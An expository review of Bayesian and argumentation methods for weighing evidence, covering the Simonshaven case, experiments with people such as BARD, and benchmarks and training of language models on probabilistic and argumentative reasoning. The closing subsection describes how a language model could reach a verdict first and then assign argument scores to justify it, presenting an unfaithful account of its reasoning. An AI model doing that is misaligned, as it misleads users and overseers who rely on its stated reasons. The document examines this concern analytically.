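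In Bex's analysis, Ed's refusal to answer questions counts against his story, because the case against him was strong enough to require a reply. Prakken gave Ed's silence no weight. Fenton and colleagues would represent a silent defendant by entering no defence evidence. How much weight to give silence is a legal question that the analysts had to decide for themselves, whether or not their methods used numbers.

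### Ranking the possibilities

Verheij's case models lie between the two groups. A case model is a ranked list of possible combinations of events and evidence. The ranking can come from probabilities, but the modeller only has to supply the order. In one version, guilt ranks first, Perry and an unknown robber tie for second, and "something else" ranks last. Probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% would fit this order, as would many others.

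Verheij then adds the evidence and removes the possibilities that the appeal court regarded as excluded: first Perry, then the unknown robber, then "something else". Only guilt is left, so it is certain in the model and, in Verheij's terms, proved beyond reasonable doubt.

Verheij was reconstructing the court's reasoning and started from its judgements, so this result doesn't independently support the conviction. The model shows that the court needed to exclude every alternative, but not whether it was right to do so. Fenton and colleagues, by contrast, still gave the man-in-the-bushes explanation a probability of 26% after considering all the evidence.

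### Reasonable doubt without a threshold

The defence only had to make another attacker plausible enough to leave a reasonable doubt, not prove that Perry killed Jenny. Di Bello argues that neither Prakken's method nor van Koppen and Mackor's explains what "plausible" means, and that both therefore lack an account of reasonable doubt.

Prakken's graph includes the claim that Perry is a "plausible alternative attacker". Di Bello thinks that putting "plausible" in the claim confuses what the evidence is meant to show with how strongly it has to show it. Another option is to treat guilt as proved only if the argument for it survives under every permitted way of resolving the conflicts. Di Bello considers this too strict, since hardly any evidence is strong enough to rule out every alternative. Counting only the plausible ways of resolving the conflicts would be more lenient, but it would make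 the definition of plausibility circular.

The scenario approach has a similar problem. Everyone can agree that the prosecution's story is better than the defence's without agreeing that it is proved beyond reasonable doubt. Van Koppen and Mackor accept that the best scenario isn't automatically good enough, but they don't say how much better it has to be.

Fenton and colleagues can answer this question with their 95% threshold, but the law doesn't set that number, and a judge who preferred 70% would convict on the same network. Still, anyone can see that the evidence and the threshold are separate choices, and can dispute either. Methods without numbers avoid a false impression of precision, but they still rely on judgements about strength, expressed through rankings, omissions and words such as "plausible".

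### Bayesian reports in court

Meester reports that Dutch courts dismissed Bayesian analyses of whole cases at least five times in a few years. One court wrote that whether guilt had been proved "is not a question that can be answered by probability theory". Another doubted that reliable numbers were available and worried that the numbers used would seem objective. Meester fears that repeated rejections will turn judges against Bayesian calculations even where they make sense.

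In a separate study, Prakken examined two court cases in which experts argued about Bayesian analyses. Argument graphs are well suited to such disputes. In his Simonshaven paper, he notes that a Bayesian network can itself be an argument for guilt, which an opponent can attack by saying that its probabilities are not based on any expertise.

Judges could also use Bayesian ideas without doing any calculations. In *Combatting Bayesian Criticism*, Hampson proposes a checklist of questions to help them avoid mistakes such as neglecting base rates or dependence. For instance, asking how likely the blood on Ed's shoes would be if he were innocent exposes the trial court's error, but doesn't determine whether the remaining evidence, taken together, proves his guilt.

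### Comparing methods without knowing the truth

Nobody outside the case knows for certain who killed Jenny, so the six analyses can't show which method is most accurate. Agreement with the appeal court doesn't establish a method's accuracy, since the court may have been wrong. Even a confession would do little to verify the figure of 74%, which allows for both guilt and innocence. To check it, we would need to know whether roughly three quarters of the defendants were guilty in many cases where the same method gave about 74%.

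The comparison also can't separate the effects of the methods from those of the analysts, because different analysts applied each method and made different decisions about what to include. If Dahlman had drawn the argument graph, it might have included the other criminal. Prakken and colleagues say that the project was not a controlled experiment, and that it is more useful for understanding how to analyse a court's reasoning than how judges should reach a decision.

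A single case can show how much work a method takes, which judgements it requires and which mistakes it helps people find. It can also show that a result is fragile, as when the Bayesian network's result proved sensitive to the number of people in the wood.

Testing accuracy requires cases with a known answer. In *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks*, van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of building networks against a known ground truth. The methods performed well when the scenarios covered every possibility. When the scenarios were incomplete, some methods gave probabilities that differed from the truth, although one that represents each scenario as a combination of events still did well. Dahlman's warning about missing alternatives therefore matters in practice, because leaving out what really happened can distort the probabilities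 of the remaining scenarios.

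## What experiments with people show

Experiments with many participants can answer questions that a single criminal case cannot. Some test which model best describes how people weigh arguments. Others test whether a formal tool helps people weigh arguments better, and these experiments need problems with a known right answer.

### Experts, liars and partisans

The network for expert testimony predicts numerically how convincing an appeal to an expert should be. In *The appeal to expert opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) tested such predictions in two experiments. Participants read dialogues between two characters and estimated how convinced one of them should be. Their ratings were "broadly consistent" with the network.

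Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, describe the assumptions behind this kind of network. An expert has accurate beliefs and a non-expert has random ones. A trustworthy source says what they believe, and an untrustworthy source says the opposite. If a source is an expert with probability e and trustworthy with probability t, they are right with probability et + (1 − e)/2. If a claim starts at 0.5 and the source endorses it, this is also the claim's new probability:

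| | Trustworthy with probability 0.9 | Trustworthy with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with probability 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Expert with probability 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Trustworthiness should therefore matter a lot for experts and very little for people who know nothing about the subject. Someone who averaged e and t would rate the dishonest expert and the honest non-expert equally, at 0.5, so ratings of these two sources are a good test of whether people combine the factors as the network does.

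Young and de-Wit think the network leaves out bias, the most important factor in politics. Suppose a listener gives a politician an 80% chance of being an expert and a 50% chance of being trustworthy. The politician then praises a policy of their own party that the listener knows has failed. Under the network's assumptions, only a dishonest expert or a non-expert could have said this, and the probability that the politician is a dishonest expert is now 80%. If the party's next policy succeeds, the network gives only a 10% chance that the politician will praise it, because a dishonest expert would call it a failure. Hardly anyone who follows politics would expect a politician to be so unlikely to praise their own party's success.

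In Young and de‐Wit's own model, a biased source endorses whatever suits their side, and an impartial one is accurate if they are an expert and guesses otherwise. If the listener starts with a 50% chance that the politician is biased towards the party, the same false claim raises it to 91%. The chance that the politician will praise the successful policy is then 95%. (The toxicologist who would call every dye harmless was biased in this sense.)

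Young and de‐Wit tested this model in two studies. The second was a preregistered replication and extension of the first. They gave the model each participant's starting beliefs, or reasonable assumptions about them, and compared its output with the beliefs participants reported after hearing from the source. They found that the model predicted how people revised their beliefs about both the claim and the source. The earlier network's good fit therefore did not guarantee that it had the right variables for every kind of source.

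Both research teams asked participants what a character in a dialogue should believe. This keeps participants' own loyalties from influencing their answers, which helps in studying how they combine evidence. But a person who reasons well about a fictional politician may do worse with a real one they dislike.

### Reading the same debate differently

In Dung's theory, the argument graph is given. To find out whether people see the same graph, Polberg and Hunter recruited 69 people online for *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017). Forty people judged each of two dialogues about flu vaccines, with 11 judging both. At each of five stages, participants rated their agreement with every statement on a seven-point scale, gave reasons, and said whether later statements were reasons for or against earlier ones.

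In the first dialogue of Polberg and Hunter's study, one speaker says that hospital staff don't need flu shots. The other replies that staff are often exposed to the virus, so the shots would be good for them. Polberg and Hunter intended the reply as an attack on the first statement, and 18 of the 40 participants read it that way. Another 18 called it a reason for the first statement.

Agreement was limited on later statements too. The table shows answers for four pairs, with the first two from the first dialogue and the others from the second:

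| Later statement and earlier statement | Reason against | Reason for | Related, can't say how | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mask is not enough, because the virus also spreads by touch; a mask is enough | 67% | 25% | 8% | 0% |
| The vaccine does not cause flu; the vaccine causes flu | 53% | 23% | 20% | 5% |
| The vaccine contains a mercury-based preservative; it contains only stabilisers and perhaps traces of antibiotics | 64% | 19% | 15% | 3% |
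| It contains only stabilisers and perhaps traces of antibiotics; it contains no mercury | 12% | 76% | 9% | 3% |

In the first dialogue, at most half of the participants recognised all the intended attacks at any one stage, and only 30% did at the last stage. Only 7 of the 40 recognised them at every stage. Some of the unintended readings are reasonable. A few participants took the preservative for a stabiliser, which makes the third pair agree. Others thought that staff shouldn't have to get a flu shot but would benefit from one, so they could accept both opening statements without contradiction.

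Nearly a quarter of participants answered that "the vaccine does not cause flu" was a reason to believe that it does, probably because they misunderstood the question. Polberg and Hunter concede that the task may have been more confusing than they expected. They therefore also analysed a core sample for each dialogue, made up of participants who had recognised the intended attacks in at least four stages, or had at least marked the statements as related. In the first dialogue, this left 16 people, none of whom gave that answer about the vaccine. But the core sample is a poor guide to how many people see the intended graph, because its members were chosen for seeing it.

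Applying Dung's rules to the intended graph of the first dialogue means accepting everything the second speaker says and rejecting everything the first speaker says. Participants generally avoided believing both of two statements they saw as conflicting, which is one condition behind such verdicts. They met two other conditions less often: a person should disbelieve a statement only if they believe an attacker, and should believe it if they disbelieve all its attackers. One explanation is that people relied on knowledge they didn't mention, so the graph omitted some of their reasons. New and correct information didn't always change their minds.

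Polberg and Hunter conclude that Dung's three verdicts (accepted, rejected and undecided) are too coarse to describe people, and that the epistemic approach, which uses degrees of belief, does better. Most participants used at least four levels of agreement over a dialogue and avoided the extremes. They also often believed attacked statements more strongly than the coherence condition allows. However, people given a seven-point scale will probably use more than three of its points, and someone who ticks "agree" for one statement and "strongly agree" for another may simply accept both. The answers are clearly not random, since random answers would usually have covered all seven levels, but they don't show that people need that many degrees of belief to reason.

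The evidence for including supports in the graph is stronger. An attack-only graph can represent some positive relations as defence, when one statement attacks another's attacker. But the statement about stabilisers supported the "no mercury" claim before anyone had attacked that claim, and 76% of answers classed it as support.

The constellations approach also suits this variety of readings, because the share of participants who drew a given graph can serve as that graph's probability. If 18 in 40 people see the opening reply as an attack, a program that plans what to say to a similar listener can give that attack a probability of 0.45. Polberg and Hunter call their results indicative, which seems right for a study of 69 people and one topic.

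### Building a network as a group

BARD, short for "Bayesian argumentation via Delphi", is a system that helps groups without specialist training build a Bayesian network and write a report from it. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the programme that produced it. Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020) describe six steps in *BARD*: understand the problem, choose the variables, draw the arrows, enter the probabilities, try the network on different scenarios, and write the report.

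At every step, group members first work alone. They can see other people's work only after publishing their own, and everyone remains anonymous. This follows the Delphi method, which tries to gain the benefits of a group while preventing a confident or senior member from dominating. A facilitator can guide the discussion and combine the results. The software also drafts explanations of the network, such as which evidence matters most.

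In one training problem, a swimmer named Sam fails a drug test. One swimmer in a hundred takes performance-enhancing drugs. The test detects 95% of those who do and wrongly flags 2% of those who don't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 47.5. The first positive sample raises the probability that Sam cheated from 1% to 32%, and a second raises it to 96%. Then Sam's doctor confirms that Sam took a permitted medicine that can trigger the test. This explains away much of the evidence, lowering the probability to 49%. A ban requires a probability of 98%, so Sam should not have been found guilty even before the doctor's statement.

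### Testing the parts and the whole

BARD combines network building with group work, and its developers first tested these separately. Korb and colleagues summarise both experiments. In the first, by Cruz and others, participants worked alone with BARD. The control group had Microsoft Word and general advice on critical thinking. The BARD users scored 0.8 standard deviations higher, based on the control group's standard deviation.

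The second experiment, by Bolger and others, covered only the choice of variables and arrows. Participants drew a network, looked at networks they were told came from other members of their group, and revised their own. The experimenters had selected those networks beforehand from earlier participants' work. Both the revised networks and the ones participants rated highest were better than their first attempts, with effect sizes between 0.5 and 1.3. This shows that people can learn from such examples, but a real group may not produce equally useful ones.

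The main experiment began with 256 people. The researchers randomly assigned 198 to 25 teams using BARD and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks, they solved three problems. The first, about smoking and cancer, was fairly standard. Of the other two, "Kernel Error" involves explaining away, and "Cyberattack" involves dependent evidence, such as a second medical test of the same type as the first, which may repeat its errors. Both had a second part with new evidence, which introduced the main difficulty.

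| Problem | Individuals' mean score | Teams' mean score | Maximum score | Effect for the whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 3.5 | 7.4 | 13 | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 18 | 2.2 |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 16 | |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 22 | 1.4 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 16 | |

These effects are very large. If the individuals' scores followed a normal distribution, an effect of 1.4 would put the average team ahead of about 92% of individuals. IARPA's target for this phase was an effect of 0.25. The teams' advantage grew in the second part of Kernel Error, as Korb and colleagues had expected, but not in the second part of Cyberattack.

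Absolute scores were low. Teams earned 41% of the available points and individuals earned 17%. Markers gave points for correct answers and for specific observations in the written justification, and even people with the right answer often left out those observations.

IARPA had planned for an independent team to run a larger test of BARD and three rival systems. The test relied on volunteers who received little compensation, and the testers stopped early without usable data because so many volunteers dropped out. The evidence for the complete BARD system therefore comes from the people who built it.

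### What else could explain the gap

The main experiment compared teams with individuals, so it can't separate the effect of Bayesian networks from that of having several people work on a problem. About five members of each team took part in a typical week. If five people in the control group had each written a report without building a network, and somebody had always picked the best one, that report would on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, assuming normally distributed scores.

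BARD's procedure included some selection, although no group always picks the best report. The facilitator was the team member with the highest score on a registration quiz, which included questions on probability. Facilitators could combine the members' reports or choose the best one, and they submitted 91 of the 114 team reports. Selection could therefore account for much of the 1.4 on Cyberattack. It explains the 2.2 on Kernel Error poorly, because reaching that figure by selection would require always picking the best of nearly 50 reports.

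Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that groups with ordinary software would have beaten groups with BARD on these problems. That is plausible, but such groups could have made the gap much smaller. They also point out that the average effect, 1.7, was twice that of the experiment with individuals, and take this as some evidence that group work adds to the benefit of networks. The raw scores make this doubtful:

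| Experiment | Control group | BARD users |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals with BARD | 32% of points | 48% of points |
| Teams with BARD | 17% of points | 41% of points |

The teams scored lower than the individuals who had used BARD alone. The effect was larger for the teams because their control group did much worse. The earlier experiment also differed in taking place in a laboratory, paying bonuses for good performance and using one different problem. The comparison therefore doesn't show that teamwork was harmful, but it is weak evidence that teamwork helped.

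The training also differed. Teams took a two-hour course on BARD, and later sessions showed them how to solve the problems with it. Individuals received a general guide to good reasoning and lessons in calculating probabilities by hand, partly by counting cases as in the ferry example. Those lessons should have narrowed the gap. But 29% of the people assigned to BARD left during training, compared with 12% of the control group, so the remaining BARD users may have been more motivated. By the last week, about half of each group had left.

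The BARD team's psychologists wrote Kernel Error and Cyberattack and their marking schemes. The markers worked independently, and disguising 30 reports to look as if they came from the other group made no detectable difference to the scores. This is good evidence that the markers weren't biased towards BARD's format, but BARD's report template may still have raised scores by reminding people what to include. In the experiment with individuals, however, the effect was 1.4 when the researchers counted only answers to explicit questions, so BARD improved more than the write-up in that experiment.

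The most important limit on the result is the kind of problem tested. Each problem stated the necessary probabilities and had a correct Bayesian answer. Participants had to work out how the facts were connected and let the software calculate, while the analysts of the Simonshaven case had to find the probabilities themselves. In *BARD*, the journal version of the system's description, Nyberg, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) accordingly limit their claim to "suitable problems". The experiments are good evidence that, for such problems, building a network helps people who would otherwise calculate by hand or guess.

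### Why a good fit does not justify a norm

Participants' ratings of expert testimony came fairly close to the Bayesian answers. In other experiments by the BARD team, people struggled with explaining away and with dependent evidence, even when they had exact figures. Neither result shows whether Bayes' rule is the right standard, because how people reason doesn't determine how they should reason.

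Hahn instead bases the Bayesian norm on arguments about consistency and accuracy, whose strength doesn't depend on how people actually reason. With this separate reason to accept the norm, experiments can measure how far people depart from it. In *How many laypeople holding a popular opinion are needed to counter an expert opinion?*, Hornikx, Harris and Boekema first calculated the number that Bayes' rule prescribes and then asked participants for theirs. For example, an expert who is right 90% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 9, and a layperson who is right 60% of the time has a ratio of 1.5. It takes six independent laypeople to outweigh the expert, since 1.5⁵ is 7.6 and 1.5⁶ is 11.4. By this standard, "two" is a wrong answer no matter how many people give it.

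A good fit to the model is weak evidence that a person's beliefs are true, because Young and de‐Wit's method starts from what each participant already thinks of the source. Someone convinced that a fraud is an impartial expert can update exactly as the model predicts and end up badly misled. A good fit also doesn't show that people calculate with Bayes' rule in their heads, since some simpler process might give similar answers.

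*A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* (2018) presents a Bayesian model of source credibility as an account of how people should use testimony. It separately takes the model's good fit with people's responses as a sign that they do use testimony this way. The fit supports using the model to simulate voters, but not the claim that voters ought to reason like it.

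The BARD experiments can't justify the Bayesian norm either, because their marking schemes counted the Bayesian answers as correct. This matters little when the problem gives all the frequencies. After Sam's first positive sample, for example, counting swimmers gives the same 32%, whatever one thinks of degrees of belief. A critic like Cohen or Pollock can accept this count and still deny that the verdict in a criminal case without such frequencies should rest on a probability.

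Whether it matters that people don't reason by Dung's rules depends on what a system is for. A program that tries to persuade a nurse to get a flu shot needs to know how the nurse reasons, mistakes included, so Polberg and Hunter's results are a good reason not to model the nurse with Dung's rules alone. A program that advises the hospital on whether the shots work needs a standard for weighing the trials, which the nurse's way of reasoning can't supply.

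## What experiments with language models show

Someone building a program to advise a hospital on flu shots today would probably start with a language model, which can read the trials and write fluent arguments about them but may weigh them badly. Shao and colleagues found that current models combine dependent reports accurately when the prompt states the correlations. Other experiments leave more of the work to the model, and some add an argument graph or train the model on correct probabilities. Most of the argument-graph experiments used small models or models from 2023 and 2024, so their results may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

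### Forming a probability and acting on it

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) separates two skills that a good adviser needs. In each problem, the model sees a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome. The model states the probability that a new case has a positive outcome. In a separate conversation, it decides whether to label the case positive, given the penalty for each of the two possible mistakes.

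Suppose a wrong positive label has a loss of 7, a wrong negative label has a loss of 3, and the correct probability that the label should be positive is 0.6. The expected loss is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for a positive label and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for a negative label, so the negative label is better. If the model gives a probability of 0.75 and picks the positive label, the decision fits that probability, and the extra expected loss of 1.0 comes from the wrong probability. If it gives 0.6 and still picks the positive label, the extra expected loss is the same but comes from the decision. Sun and colleagues divide each loss by the largest possible one, here 7.

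With one feature or none, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort had no loss at all, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. With five features, the average losses were:

| Model and reasoning effort | Total loss | Loss from the stated probability | Loss from the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
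| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, none | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

The negative number means that Gemini's decisions were better than its stated probabilities implied.

Some of these losses may not be errors in reasoning. The correct probability depended only on how many features a case had, but nobody told the models this. A table with five features has 300 rows, but often only five or ten of them match the new case exactly. When Sun and colleagues instead treated the share of positive outcomes among the exact matches as the correct answer, GPT-5.5's loss at medium effort fell to about zero. So GPT-5.5 apparently used the narrowest group, as in the example of the academic in Denmark, even though that group contained few cases.

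Sun and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the decision. At medium reasoning effort, it reliably chose the better label. Without reasoning, it did so in only 87% to 90% of cases, so it made some mistakes even when it didn't have to judge the evidence.

### Training on correct probabilities

To find out whether training helps, Sun and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. In one task, the model read a description of the weather, estimated the probability of significant or severe hail, and decided whether to issue a warning. The correct probabilities came from HailFinder, a Bayesian network with 56 variables that experts had designed. When the researchers asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, training changed the losses as follows:

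| Training | Change in loss from the stated probability | Change in total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for accurate probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 |
| Rewards for good decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 |
| Half the examples of each kind | −0.136 | −0.159 |

The model trained only on decisions issued much better warnings but barely improved at stating how likely hail was. The model trained only on probabilities had the opposite problem. When this model stated its probability first and then decided in the same conversation, its total loss fell by 0.111 instead of 0.024, so part of the remedy is to let the model see its stated probability when it decides. A task with clinical notes and a repetition with Llama 3.1 8B led to broadly the same conclusions.

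"Bayesian teaching", which Qiu, Sha and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, trains a model on the answers of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. These answers are probabilities rather than actual outcomes. After the ferry clerk's message, for example, the ideal answer is 0.69, although the ferry either ran or didn't. Such answers show the model how far one message should move a belief, whereas a model trained on yes-or-no outcomes has to infer the 0.69 from many similar cases. Sun and colleagues cite this method as earlier work on whether training improves belief updating and carries over to conversations with users.

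In all of this work, the probability model supplies the right answers during training, and the language model doesn't use a Bayesian network when it answers. The results therefore show that language models can learn to state better probabilities. They don't show whether using a network while answering would help.

### Following the rules of argumentation

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply the rules of ASPIC+. The benchmark has 1,440 problems of twelve kinds. In the drug example, one kind of problem would give the model the premises, rules and rankings, and the model would have to decide whether "the drug is safe" is accepted. In another, the model would have to add something that defeats or rescues this claim. An argumentation engine computes the right answers. When the model has to change the dispute, the engine makes the proposed change and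 checks whether it has the required effect.

Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models, but no Claude models and none of OpenAI's proprietary GPT models. The table shows the share of problems that some of them solved completely, each at its best reasoning setting:

| Model | All problems | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 76.7% | 49.6% |
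| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3% | 58.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% | 45.2% | 16.0% |

Models often got most of an answer right. When Qwen3.5 27B had to determine the status of several claims, it scored 88.7 out of 100 for partial correctness but solved only 35.8% of the problems completely. A partly correct answer may be enough to summarize a debate, but one wrong status can reverse a verdict.

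Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of the problems in which an argument's last rule determines its rank, and 71.8% of those in which its weakest part does. This comparison is rough because the two groups contained different problems. The two methods gave opposite verdicts in the snoring professor example, so a model that is told to use one but switches to the other could reach the opposite of the correct verdict in such a case.

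Training on fresh problems raised the small Qwen3.5-4B's success rate from 20.4% to 53.3%. The rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on problems that require changing the dispute, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on those that require analyzing it. Training didn't help on Belief-R, a separate test of whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence warrants it, and the model almost never did so before or after training. This is a serious gap because the main purpose of defeasible reasoning is to allow conclusions to be withdrawn.

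A perfect score on ArgGYM would show that a model follows ASPIC+, given somebody's ranking of the arguments, but not that the accepted conclusions are probable. Since an engine can already compute the verdicts exactly, a designer can use the language model only to write the arguments and leave the verdicts to the engine.

### Argumentative language models

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, divide the work in this way. Their method checks whether a claim is true in four steps:

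1. The language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. It may decline if it finds no convincing argument.
2. In a new prompt, the model rates each argument between 0% and 100%, considering both whether the argument is true and how well it supports or refutes the claim.
3. The claim gets a starting score, which is either 0.5 or the model's own estimate.
4. The DF-QuAD rule computes the claim's final strength. The verdict is "true" if the strength is above 0.5.

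In a larger version, each of the two arguments also gets an argument for it and one against it.

One of their examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model Mixtral answered that this was false, both when asked directly and when told to reason step by step. With the new method, it wrote a supporting argument, which began with the statement that Kepler's works were controversial, and rated it 0.85. It also wrote an opposing argument, which began with the statement that precise historical records were not available, and rated it 0.70. The claim's final strength was 0.75, so the verdict was "true".

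The two arguments' scores differ by 0.15, so DF-QuAD moves the claim's score 15% of the way from its starting point to 1. To end at 0.75, the claim must have started at about 0.71. The arguments therefore raised the score by only 0.04, and the rest was Mixtral's own estimate, for which the graph contains no reasons. From a neutral start of 0.5, the result would have been 0.575. The arguments are also weak. Being controversial does not mean being banned in Spain, and a lack of records is a reason for doubt but not evidence that there was no ban.

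Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set covers common misconceptions, one requires several steps of reasoning, and one comes from medical exams. They used seven models: Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. They also tried the larger GPT-4o on the medical claims. With one argument on each side, the results were:

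| Method | Accuracy, average of seven models on three sets | Accuracy of GPT-4o on medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 66.4% | 85% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 68.1% | 85% |
| Model's stated confidence in the claim | 65.7% | 82% |
| Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 60.4% | 74% |
| Arguments, claim starts at the model's estimate | 66.0% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to step-by-step reasoning, which is fair for the last row. But that row also uses the model's own estimate of the claim, and asking the model for its confidence without any arguments is about as accurate. When the answer depended only on the arguments, accuracy was about six points lower for the seven models, and eleven points lower for GPT-4o, than when the models were asked directly. Adding the second layer of arguments changed the averages by about one point at most. In this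 experiment, writing out the arguments did not make the models more accurate.

A design in which a judge model compares arguments in pairs may do better. *ART* reports significantly higher accuracy with this method than with direct or step-by-step prompting.

### What a user can contest

The method's main advantage is that people can correct it. In another example with Mixtral, the verdict on a true claim was "false" because the opposing argument had a score of 0.9. A user who noticed that this argument was fallacious could lower its score to 0.5, which would change the verdict to "true". Freedman and colleagues prove that such corrections never backfire under DF-QuAD, a guarantee that users don't have when they ask a chatbot to reconsider. For example, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side, or adding a new one, can't lower the claim's strength.

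In Dejl and colleagues' web application, users can also upload documents for the model to draw on, or enter new information in a chat, which the program turns into arguments. These corrections affect only the claim at hand, so if the model relies on the same fallacy later, somebody has to correct it again. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) therefore aims for corrections that apply to more than one case.

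The guarantee covers only the direction in which a score moves, so users can still move it the wrong way. Freedman and colleagues planned to test the method with people, but their 2026 follow-up paper still listed such tests as future work. It is therefore still unclear whether users notice bad arguments or mainly lower the scores of arguments they dislike.

### Where the scores come from

The verdict depends on the scores, so in 2025 Zhou and colleagues compared four ways to obtain them, using Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is in an argument. In the other three, the model writes ten versions of the argument, and each method uses a different measure of how closely their meanings agree.

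Asking directly gave the best accuracy in 25 of 36 tests. In the other 11, it was not significantly worse than the best method. A likely reason is that the other methods measure consistency, and a model can write the same bad argument ten times. Zhou and colleagues also suspect that these methods work less well on long texts, and that converting the results to a 0-to-1 scale adds noise. They ran each test only once.

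Breaking a judgement into smaller parts can make models agree more with each other. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, had six models judge debates with 20 or 40 arguments each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-5.2 Chat and MiMo-V2-Flash. When they ranked all the arguments directly, two models disagreed on the order of roughly a third of the pairs of arguments. Disagreement fell to 19% when each model instead rated only how strongly one argument attacks another, and a fixed rule turned these ratings into a ranking.

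This makes the judges more consistent, but consistency doesn't show that their scores are accurate, since judges would agree perfectly if they ranked arguments by length. Misra and colleagues say that their scores don't measure truth, and they found no correlation between the scores and how convincing people found the arguments.

### Training a model to argue

In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (May 2026), Freedman, Dejl and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for this procedure instead of relying on the untrained model's scores. Their version also answers "uncertain" when a claim's strength is between one third and two thirds. Every claim starts at 0.5, so its final strength depends only on the arguments.

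Nobody has to label the arguments as good or bad. If a true claim ends with a strength of 0.4, the training program can calculate how a small change in each argument's score would have changed that strength. It then adjusts the scoring model to score similar supporting arguments higher and similar opposing arguments lower.

The researchers tested the result on 750 claims, divided evenly among true, false and uncertain, and on 1,746 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC collection. Most AVeriTeC claims are false, so for that collection the table gives the average of the accuracies for the three answers.

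| Method | 750 balanced claims | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled claims | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct answer, reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Arguments with untrained scores | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments with trained scores | 67.7% | 46.0% |

Training the scores removed the disadvantage of using arguments, at least for this small model. The argument-based method led by only 1.8 points on the balanced claims, and a direct method was ahead on AVeriTeC. Training the model to write better arguments had much less effect, adding 0.6 points on the balanced claims and 2.0 on AVeriTeC when the scores were untrained.

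### Retrieved documents and forecasts

Freedman and colleagues' methods draw arguments from the model's memory, so a false memory can become a premise. ArgRAG, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses retrieved documents instead. *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) describes ArgRAG as linking a claim to passages that support or attack it, then computing the claim's strength with a gradual semantics. ArgRAG needs no extra training. Users can check each passage, which is a clear improvement over an argument with no source.

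ArgRAG also permits cycles, so passages can support each other, which could make copied evidence look even stronger. The pages about Veramoor, for instance, would appear in such a graph as many agreeing passages.

Gorur, Rago and Toni have adapted the approach to forecasting. In their system, several agents, which can run on different language models, search for sources and extract arguments from them. Dejl and colleagues' application can also handle forecasting questions, such as whether Ukraine will join the EU before 2030. Forecasts are a good test for these methods because the answer isn't in the training data and eventually becomes known. They also need more than a verdict of true or false, because a government would prepare very differently for an event with a probability of 0.45 than for one with a probability of 0.01, even though both count as "false".

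### Does the graph show how the model decided?

Freedman and colleagues call their 2026 method "faithful, by construction" because a fixed calculation derives the verdict from the arguments and their scores. This is true of the last step. The verdict can't contradict the written arguments and scores, whereas in ordinary step-by-step reasoning a model can give an answer that doesn't match what it wrote. But the language model produces the scores, and the graph doesn't show why one argument got 0.85 and another 0.70.

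The model also has the claim as input when it scores an argument, so it could judge the claim first and then give high scores to arguments that support that judgement. The graph would appear to derive the verdict from the arguments, even though the verdict had determined their scores. Training for correct verdicts may encourage this, since it rewards any scores that lead to the right answer.

Freedman and colleagues found that the scores that best predicted the truth were a worse guide to argument quality than untrained scores, which suggests that the concern is justified. They measured how closely the scores matched the expected order of quality, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Untrained scores reached 0.88, but the trained scores that were most accurate on the balanced claims reached only 0.71. Extra training on the order of the arguments raised this to 0.92, but accuracy on the balanced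 claims fell from 67.7% to 58.4%.

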